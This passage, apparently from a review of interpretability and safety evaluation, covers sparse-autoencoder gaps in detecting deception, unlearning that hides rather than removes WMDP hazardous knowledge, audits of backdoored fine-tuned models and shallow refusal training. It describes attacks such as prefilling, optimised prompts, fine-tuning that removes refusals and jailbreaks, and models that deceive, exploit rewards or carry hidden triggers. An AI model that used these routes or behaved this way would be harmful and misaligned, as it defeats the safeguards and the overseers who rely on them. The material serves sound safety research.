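Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Such a split does little harm if the researcher notices both latents.

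Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin's group studied Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short", carried that information instead. Its direction had a "starts with S" component only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing latent 1085 made the model much worse at giving the word's first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect.

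The sparsity penalty explains this. Every word that is "short" also "starts with S", so an accurate dictionary would have to activate two latents each time it appears. If the latent for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, one is enough, which reduces the penalty as it did for the blue square. In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

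Deception plausibly has the same structure, since every concealed loss or forged document is also a case of deception. Suppose an AI agent files a misleading report about a failed trade, and the latent labelled "deception" stays at zero. There are several possible reasons:

| Reason for the silence | Example | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | The agent misread the accounts | See what information the agent had |
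| Splitting | The latent covers spoken lies, and another covers false reports | Find which latents fire on known false reports |
| Absorption | A latent for hidden losses includes the deception direction | Train a probe for deception and look for cases that only the probe catches |
| Never learned | No latent covers this kind of deception | Try other dictionaries, and test what the reconstruction leaves out |
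| Wrong label | The latent responds to stories about liars | Test it on honest summaries of such stories |

Only the first would justify saying that the agent was honest.

*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a real case of this. It used Gemma Scope to examine lies told in a strategy game and some examples of insider trading. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the lies, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The result shows that the labels were a poor guide, but not which of the last four reasons was responsible. Two of the other inactive latents were labelled "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts", and there was little reason to expect those to activate in a game.

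Choosing latents by their behaviour instead of their labels can work better. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the latents whose activity differed most between truthful and deceptive instructions, and found a few that were almost always active under one type of instruction and inactive under the other. But as with neurons, these latents might be responding to the instruction rather than to the lie.

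### How often latents miss, and which ones matter

Researchers usually work out what a latent means from texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the fraction that also activated the latent. This fraction averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, but 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. At the lower rate, a latent for harmful requests would miss about one in seven requests that closely resemble the examples known to activate it.

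Some latents did much worse despite high interpretability scores. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The generated texts don't seem to be the cause. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. However, the test excludes latents that fire fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and a latent for a rare kind of deception could easily be among them.

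The average over latents can also mislead, because some latents are used much more than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that an SAE should provide "atomic interpretable units" and derives five criteria. Each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have one latent, the latents should cover all the concepts, every latent should be used, and only a few should be active at once. An SAE with too few latents has to omit or merge concepts, and one with too many will have unused or duplicate latents. Nobody knows how many concepts a layer contains, so nobody can calculate the right number of latents in advance.

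Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sorted the latents by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a latent supplies. They then gave a language model a description of a latent and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they activate that latent. The model got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The difference is small, and in two of the seven types of SAE the dominant latents did not score significantly lower. The difference in redundancy was larger, with the dominant latents in the median SAE having 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

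Some of these near-duplicates have similar effects but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open model, one latent fired 316 times, after "the", and another fired 57 times, in possessive contexts. They fired together only seven times. Yet adding either one's direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same test word by a similar amount. Someone who switched off only one latent could wrongly conclude that the direction has no effect in contexts where the other fires.

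### Latents found in random networks

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to argue that researchers should also run their methods on networks with random weights, which can't have learned anything.

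*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, automated scoring rated the two sets of latents about equally interpretable. But latents from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, even in later layers, where latents from the trained models became less token-specific. A latent can therefore get a high interpretability score just by tracking a particular token in the input.

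Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's dictionary contains a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception.

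They then trained SAEs on real models while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In one version, the decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version scored slightly lower than ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

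The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against SAEs than it appears, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its length, which is enough to capture considerable real structure. When the team froze the decoder completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, though one such SAE still matched an ordinary one at detecting concepts. The team describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

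### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Dictionaries can differ even when only the random starting values change. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

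The unstable latents had less effect on the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them to make up for their firing less often. Their descriptions also mentioned fragments of words more often (39% against 11%). But the subspace they spanned together stayed much the same from run to run, even though the individual directions changed, so they weren't just noise.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one run finds three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds them along

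$$\tfrac13(2,\,2,\,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,\,2,\,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,\,-1,\,2)$$

No latent in one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none would count as reappearing. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues produced the effect with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

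In the real SAEs, the strongest directions among one run's unstable latents also explained the unstable latents in other runs well. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and subspaces that large overlap a lot. In a second test, which is less open to this objection, a classifier trained to identify the unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another. The researchers don't claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable latent.

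The share of unstable latents also depends on the type of SAE. In SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, though these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. This fits the results of Leask and colleagues, who compared SAEs of this type and of the same size and found close matches for 94% of latents.

If a deception latent appears in only one run, a researcher could make the claim about the subspace instead and test whether the activations within it change when the model lies. A latent that appears in every run is a more reliable unit, but it could still have the same gap each time, because training favors absorbing general features into specific ones in every run.

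Stability at least passes the random-network test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores.

### Simple probes and the case for imperfect dictionaries

For detecting a known problem, a probe trained directly on the activations is often at least as good as an SAE. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match them on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that early gains repeatedly vanished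 once they found a strong enough baseline. For deception in Gemma-2-27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes on SAE latents did about as well as probes on the full activations, or slightly worse, on most datasets. The main exception was the harm-pressure setting, where signs of deception overlap with other safety-related signals and latents improved some of the probes.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports a better result for SAEs. The task was to tell refused harmful prompts from harmless ones in Gemma-2-2B, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on scores derived from 50 selected latents reached 0.79, while a single difference-of-means direction, a weaker baseline than the trained probes in the DeepMind test, reached 0.55. A probe on the same latents' ordinary activations reached only 0.66, so most of the gain came from the scoring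 method.

Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such contests don't test whether SAEs find the right concepts, since even a perfect dictionary might not beat a probe trained on labelled examples of exactly what it must detect. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the concept. Both sides agreed that SAEs can still help researchers form hypotheses. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases where nobody can train a probe for the unwanted behaviour because nobody has data that isolates it.

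A dictionary doesn't have to be canonical for these uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task, because no size was best for every dataset in their tests of single latents. A researcher looking for leads can accept a dictionary with gaps, because each lead can be tested in other ways. Someone who wants to show that a model is *not* deceptive can't accept gaps, because the evidence of deception might be in one of them.

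*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a method that defends models against jailbreaks using SAE latents, which it selects without using their descriptions. The researchers found it hard to explain the model's behaviour from the individual latents. Many of the selected latents were active for a plain harmful request but suppressed when the same request came inside a jailbreak. A monitor that treated inactive latents as a sign of safety would miss those jailbreaks.

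## Test scores and internal traces after unlearning and fine-tuning

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning aims to remove it through further training on the material the model should lose. Developers usually judge unlearning by testing the model with a set of questions and counting a low score as success. Researchers have found that many models with low scores still have much of the knowledge.

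Whether unlearning has failed when a model keeps the knowledge depends on the aim. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims. Exact unlearning should produce the same model that training without the unwanted data would have produced. Approximate unlearning should reduce the data's statistical influence. Heuristic unlearning, common in AI safety, should produce a model that won't generate the unwanted content. A model that kept the knowledge but never revealed it would fail as exact unlearning but succeed as heuristic unlearning.

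### What a WMDP score measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), is a standard test of hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It is a proxy because answering questions about a dangerous subject isn't the same as being able to carry out an attack.

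An unlearning method typically uses a forget set, such as papers on hacking, and a retain set of ordinary text that helps preserve the model's other knowledge. Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) therefore describes the ideal result as about 25% on WMDP with no loss on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. In the paper's tests on two models, gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly, lowered WMDP scores to nearly 25% but also cut MMLU scores substantially.

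The 25% target may itself be too low. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions to be about harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The original model got 58% of the test right. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the others, it would score

$$\frac{0.25\times108+0.58\times20}{128}\approx 0.30$$

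A model that scores 25% has therefore probably lost some harmless knowledge too.

A low score also does not show that the knowledge has been removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs. The method lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU score fell by less than one percentage point. This is nearly perfect unlearning by the usual two scores, but the method changed none of the model's weights, so the knowledge was still encoded in them.

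### Choosing a letter and ranking the answers

The result also depends on what counts as the model's answer. Feng and colleagues compare two rules:

$$\text{letter: } \arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell\mid p) \qquad\qquad \text{text: } \arg\max_{a\in\{a_1,\dots,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a\mid q)$$

In the letter rule, $p$ is the question followed by four lettered options, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability of coming next. In the text rule, $q$ is the question alone, and the answer is the option with the highest average log probability per token, where $|a|$ is the option's length in tokens. Suppose the correct option has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and each wrong option has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are −0.80 and −1.41, so the model is correct under the text rule. Under the letter rule, the same model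 could give each of the four letters a probability of 0.25 and appear to be guessing.

In Part 2 of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that others had trained to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. According to ifeng's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, there were 23 of these models, and some scored close to 25% when they answered by choosing a letter. But when the researchers compared how probable each model found the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

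The count covers models, but the conclusion is about methods, so the number of models each method contributed matters. A model that doesn't know the correct answer might also rank it first if the wrong options read less naturally. Running the same test on a model that had never seen the hazardous material would show how often this happens.

### How training can hide an answer

The stronger evidence comes from inside the models. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the number or arrangement of its neurons, so every neuron in an unlearned model has a counterpart in the original. Shone and Dunlap compared the two models to see how each family of methods lowers the score.

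ifeng describes two broad mechanisms. The first resembles a backdoor, a behaviour that training attaches to a particular trigger. Text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's internal calculations, but the model works normally on other subjects. The methods that looked most successful by the letter rule belonged to this group. In the second, found with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the correct answer seems to form partway through the layers, but other answers outrank it near the output. Both mechanisms are side effects of training for a lower score and don't involve deliberate concealment by the model.

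To test these explanations, the researchers restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state in several models, which returned some suppressed answers to first place. In models trained with K-FADE or CUT, a single correction applied to all the questions raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The starting shares are below half, so these models would probably have seemed to have forgotten even by the text rule, and the count of 14 may be too low.

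Restoring a neuron to its state in the original model could also bring in information about the answers from that model. This is a reasonable worry about the first experiment but less of one about the second, because a single correction shared by all the questions is unlikely to contain hundreds of different answers.

Earlier work on CUT, which *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes is also called RMU, supports the same conclusion. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) found that RMU mostly floods the residual stream with "junk" in hazardous contexts, and that clearing the junk restored a significant proportion of the knowledge, but not all. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), K-FADE's developers observed that K-FADE and RMU both make a model produce gibberish on a narrow range of topics. They call the WMDP task "output suppression", so evidence that the knowledge survives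 doesn't contradict their results on that task.

Removing knowledge is also harder than suppressing it, at least if facts are as spread out across neurons as they seem to be. ifeng reports that for 15 of the 18 facts in the companion study, researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each fact. After one such change, a model said that Jorge Luis Borges, rather than Gabriel García Márquez, wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. Real forgetting may therefore look like a plausible mistake, while the gibberish that some models produce after unlearning is more like interference.

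### Tests by other teams

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used test answers to check whether models still held facts they had supposedly lost. They retrained the models on some of those facts, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first group. ifeng reports that accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites this among several results suggesting that substantial information can remain in the weights.

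Feng and colleagues describe a case from Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. A tiny amount of further training on material outside the forget set raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. It's hard to see how so little training on other material could have taught the model the answers.

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled study at Microsoft Research. Standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but the team could still draw it out by altering the questions and using strategic prompts. They recovered the facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is the maximum, not an average, so it shows how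 badly a standard test can mislead but not how often it does.

Benchmarks have been slow to include such checks. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly used multiple-choice questions, not open-ended ones, to judge whether capabilities had been removed. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended the WMDP benchmark by trying to extract the unlearned information. They also added boundary questions, which are harmless but close in meaning to the hazardous material, because unlearning can damage a model's knowledge of ordinary biology or network administration even if the model still does well on a broad exam such as MMLU.

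### When the test supplies the answer

Attempts to recover unlearned knowledge can also overstate how much of it the model retained. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about some fictional authors and tested it on questions about others. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it couldn't have known about them, and facts about one author shouldn't help with another. Its accuracy on the other authors still rose significantly, evidently because the questions contain patterns that help a model choose the right option. In an unlearning test, the same improvement would look like recovered knowledge. One way to check is to give the same training to a model that never knew the facts and subtract its improvement from the unlearned model's.

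Prompts can cause the same problem. Łucki and colleagues used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Specifying the correct option takes 2 bits per question, so doing this for 55% of the questions takes about 1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could contain all those answers.

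This calculation shows only that the string had enough room to hold the answers. The search for the string used fewer than ten questions, so it had little opportunity to pick up the answers to the rest. A second experiment is more convincing. Feng's team trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it had memorised them, optimised a string on that copy, and then gave the string to the original model. The original had never been through unlearning, yet its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of this gain may come from getting better at choosing answer letters rather than from new knowledge of biology, but either explanation would undermine the claim that a similar rise in an unlearned model proves the knowledge had survived.

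The letter and text rules disagreed in these tests too, but in the opposite direction from Shone and Dunlap's. Further training tended to restore the unlearned models' accuracy by the letter rule, but not to the same extent by the text rule, particularly after NPO. A third test used the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject and measured how often a short added text could lead a model to the right answer. The ranking of the methods depended on what the model had to do:

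| Task | Effect of unlearning on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Make the correct letter the most likely of the four | Slightly lower with RMU and NPO |
| Make the correct letter the most likely of all possible tokens | Much lower with RMU and NPO |
| Write out the correct answer | Lower with RMU, but often higher with NPO than in the original model |

### Hidden behaviour after fine-tuning

Comparing a model with its original can also reveal what fine-tuning added. Shone and Dunlap did this for models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The rest had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of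 numbers. The team looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

If so, a neuron whose role is already clear in the original model can give a clue to what the fine-tuned model has learned. The team tested this in a blind audit of 68 models fine-tuned with LoRA. As ifeng reports, 63 came from public sources and the team trained the other five. Of the 68, 58 had hidden behaviours, such as believing false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward, or assuming the user's gender. The other ten were clean controls. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, had no information about how each model had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools.

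| What the auditor could use | Correct audits, out of 174 |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the direction that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Neuron readings therefore added 14 of the 35 percentage points, and a tool that works with directions added the other 21. The 174 audits cover only 58 models, so they aren't 174 independent pieces of evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, although it had descriptions of the training to compare them with. The percentages exclude the ten clean models, so they don't measure how often an auditor with more tools would find a problem that wasn't there.

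The extra tools mattered most when the outputs didn't reveal the behaviour. One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. The auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a different internal tool, which describes activations in ordinary language. Agents using it did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

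The neurons that Shone and Dunlap chose were usually worse at detecting harmful text than trained classifiers, though generally better than keyword and similarity search. Steering a model's behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Because neurons need no labelled examples, they are most useful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for.

### From an internal trace to behaviour

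A trace of knowledge inside a model doesn't show that the knowledge will ever affect what the model does. The text rule, for example, only compares the probabilities of four options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion and each wrong option, of the same length, one in ten billion. The model would be correct under this rule, but it would write that answer only about once in a billion attempts. Feng and colleagues found a less extreme gap when they used an optimised prompt on an unlearned model. The model scored 53.9% on the biology questions by the letter rule, but only 26.3% when it had to write its answers.

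Anthropic reported that simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a probe direction from the six questions in that work and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Pushing the activations along this direction worked no better than pushing them along random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user would not normally know the trigger. Here too, a readable direction gave little control, although the failure of one kind of push doesn't prove that the direction plays no part in the backdoor.

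A lack of visible behaviour can also mislead. The model with the 2027 trigger would pass any test that didn't mention the year, but its internal trace would still matter when 2027 arrived. A trace is therefore best treated as a reason to look for conditions that make the behaviour appear. If a thorough search finds none, the trace is less worrying, but the search has to cover the ways people will use the model, including open-ended questions.

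The risk also depends on what people can do to the model. Knowledge that no prompt can elicit poses little immediate danger if people can use the model only through a chat service. If they can download the weights, they can train the model further, so knowledge that returns after a little training is a risk even if the model answered every question wrong before that training. Removing the knowledge completely wouldn't eliminate the risk either. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model that has lost one route to a harmful result may find another, such as a way to make a dangerous substance from different materials.

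## The first words of an answer and the rest of it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but users see its effects only in the tokens the model writes. Researchers can therefore also compare two versions of a model token by token to see where in an answer the training made a difference. In several chat models, refusal training mainly changed the first few tokens.

### Comparing two models at one position

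At each position $t$ of an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the aligned model's probabilities are from the base model's:

$$D_t = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the aligned model's probability for $w$ to the other model's, weighted by the aligned model's probability. The sum is zero if the two models assign every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

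Suppose the answer is "Sure, here", and the models have only two words to choose from at each position:

| Position | Options | Aligned model | Base model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | "Sorry" or "Sure" | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.15 |
| Second, after "Sure" | "here" or "but" | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.02 |

The first value is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 - 0.208$, or about 1.15, so the first word accounts for 98% of the total. The aligned model is much less likely to start with "Sure", but after "Sure" it continues almost exactly as the base model would.

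The second value would have been different if the answer had begun with "Sorry". A divergence at position 20 is therefore specific to one text, and researchers have to choose which text to use.

### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, then measured the KL divergence between each pair's next-token predictions on those answers. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. They called this pattern shallow safety alignment and said that most of the KL "budget" went to the first few tokens. Strictly, the values at each position add up to the total divergence only when averaged over answers that the aligned model writes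 itself, and it would almost never write these. The measurements instead describe how the model would behave if something had already pushed it into a harmful answer.

One way to push a model toward a harmful answer is prefilling, which means supplying the first tokens of the answer and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers without prefilling, but it gave them 42% of the time when it started from the first five tokens of a harmful answer and 57% of the time when it started from the first 40.

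Prefilling can also reduce harmful answers. The base version of Gemma gave harmful answers to 85% of the requests, but to only 1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The aligned version, with no prefilling, gave harmful answers to 2%. A test that only counts harmful answers would therefore rate the prefilled base model as slightly safer than the aligned one.

The refusal rate over whole answers has the same weakness. If harmful answers occur only after a compliant opening, then

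$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose one model starts to comply with 1% of harmful requests and always goes on to give a harmful answer. Another starts to comply with 10% but goes on to give a harmful answer in only a tenth of those cases. Both give harmful answers 1% of the time. If an attacker can choose the first words of the answer, the first model will give a harmful answer every time and the second only 10% of the time.

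Shallow alignment also helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 89%. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens most. When the team penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Wei and colleagues had found that freezing weights protected against fine-tuning much less, although they used different fine-tuning data. The penalty is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

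The pattern also appears in a model that Qi and colleagues didn't test. *SafeSteer* (2026) attributes a failure of its method to safeguards in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that lie almost entirely in the first few tokens of an answer. The method looks for the tokens that matter most for safety, but it mostly picked out line breaks in answers the model wrote without extra steering towards refusal.

### Why training changes the opening most

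Refusal training usually covers the whole refusal, so it isn't obvious why it should mainly affect the start. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the base model can already finish a refusal. Once the text reads "I cannot fulfill", a model trained on ordinary writing will tend to carry on refusing, so training on the later tokens changes it little.

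In the simplest kind of training on example refusals, the loss at each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, pushes up the token's score in proportion to $1-p$. If the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word and gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.98 for "Sorry" and 0.01 for the later word.

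The formal argument assumes that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token in the text a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ one chooses, however small. This has to hold for harmful answers as well as refusals. Lyu and colleagues then prove that the gradient of the late predictions with respect to the weights is smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. This has two consequences. The late tokens of a refusal contribute little to training, and changes made for the sake of the early tokens hardly move the late predictions, because a nearly certain prediction is hard to shift. After one small training step, the late predictions are still nearly certain, so the argument applies again to the next step. The proof covers a fixed number of steps with a small enough learning rate. It also covers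 direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The assumption is much stronger than what the team measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose quickly after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues accept that this supports only a "soft" version of the assumption, and argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible. But with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit becomes $C$, so the theorem no longer guarantees any reduction in the gradient. It still explains why training should favour the opening, but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

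The average could also hide differences among late tokens. Some may have probabilities near 1, where the argument works well, and others may be much less certain. Many of the uncertain ones probably involve only a choice of wording, such as between "help with that" and "assist with that". Training could change those probabilities considerably without making the model any safer.

Another reason, Qi and colleagues suggest, is that training rarely includes answers with harmful openings. People who write example answers don't normally begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own answers, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for the scoring to penalise.

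To test whether supplying the missing cases would help, the team further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. About half of the training cases included up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The success rate of prefilling fell from 42% to 3% with five tokens and from 57% to 4.5% with 40, and the divergence in the later tokens rose. The model's score on ordinary requests fell slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against an older model to 49.5%. Training also has to cover answers that start as proper refusals but go wrong later.

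### Newer training methods

Several newer methods change more of the answer. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained models with DPO in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. They started from three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals had already been removed. To see how deep the effect went, they took 200 unsafe answers and measured the suppression of each token, which compares its probability before and after the training:

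$$s_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Unlike the KL divergence, suppression is measured only on the token that actually comes next in the unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, it averaged 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely after the staged version. Even standard DPO therefore affected tokens well past the opening.

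Suppression doesn't show what the model would write instead, which could be a refusal, gibberish or the same instructions in other words. The prefilling results are more informative. The staged version lowered the success rate from 42% to 29% in Llama, from 60% to 24% in Qwen and from 34% to 15% in Yi. These are large improvements, but much smaller than the change in suppression might suggest.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They rewarded the models for recognising harmful intent in their reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping their reasoning and answers consistent, and offering useful alternatives. The trained models' KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests but low on general tasks.

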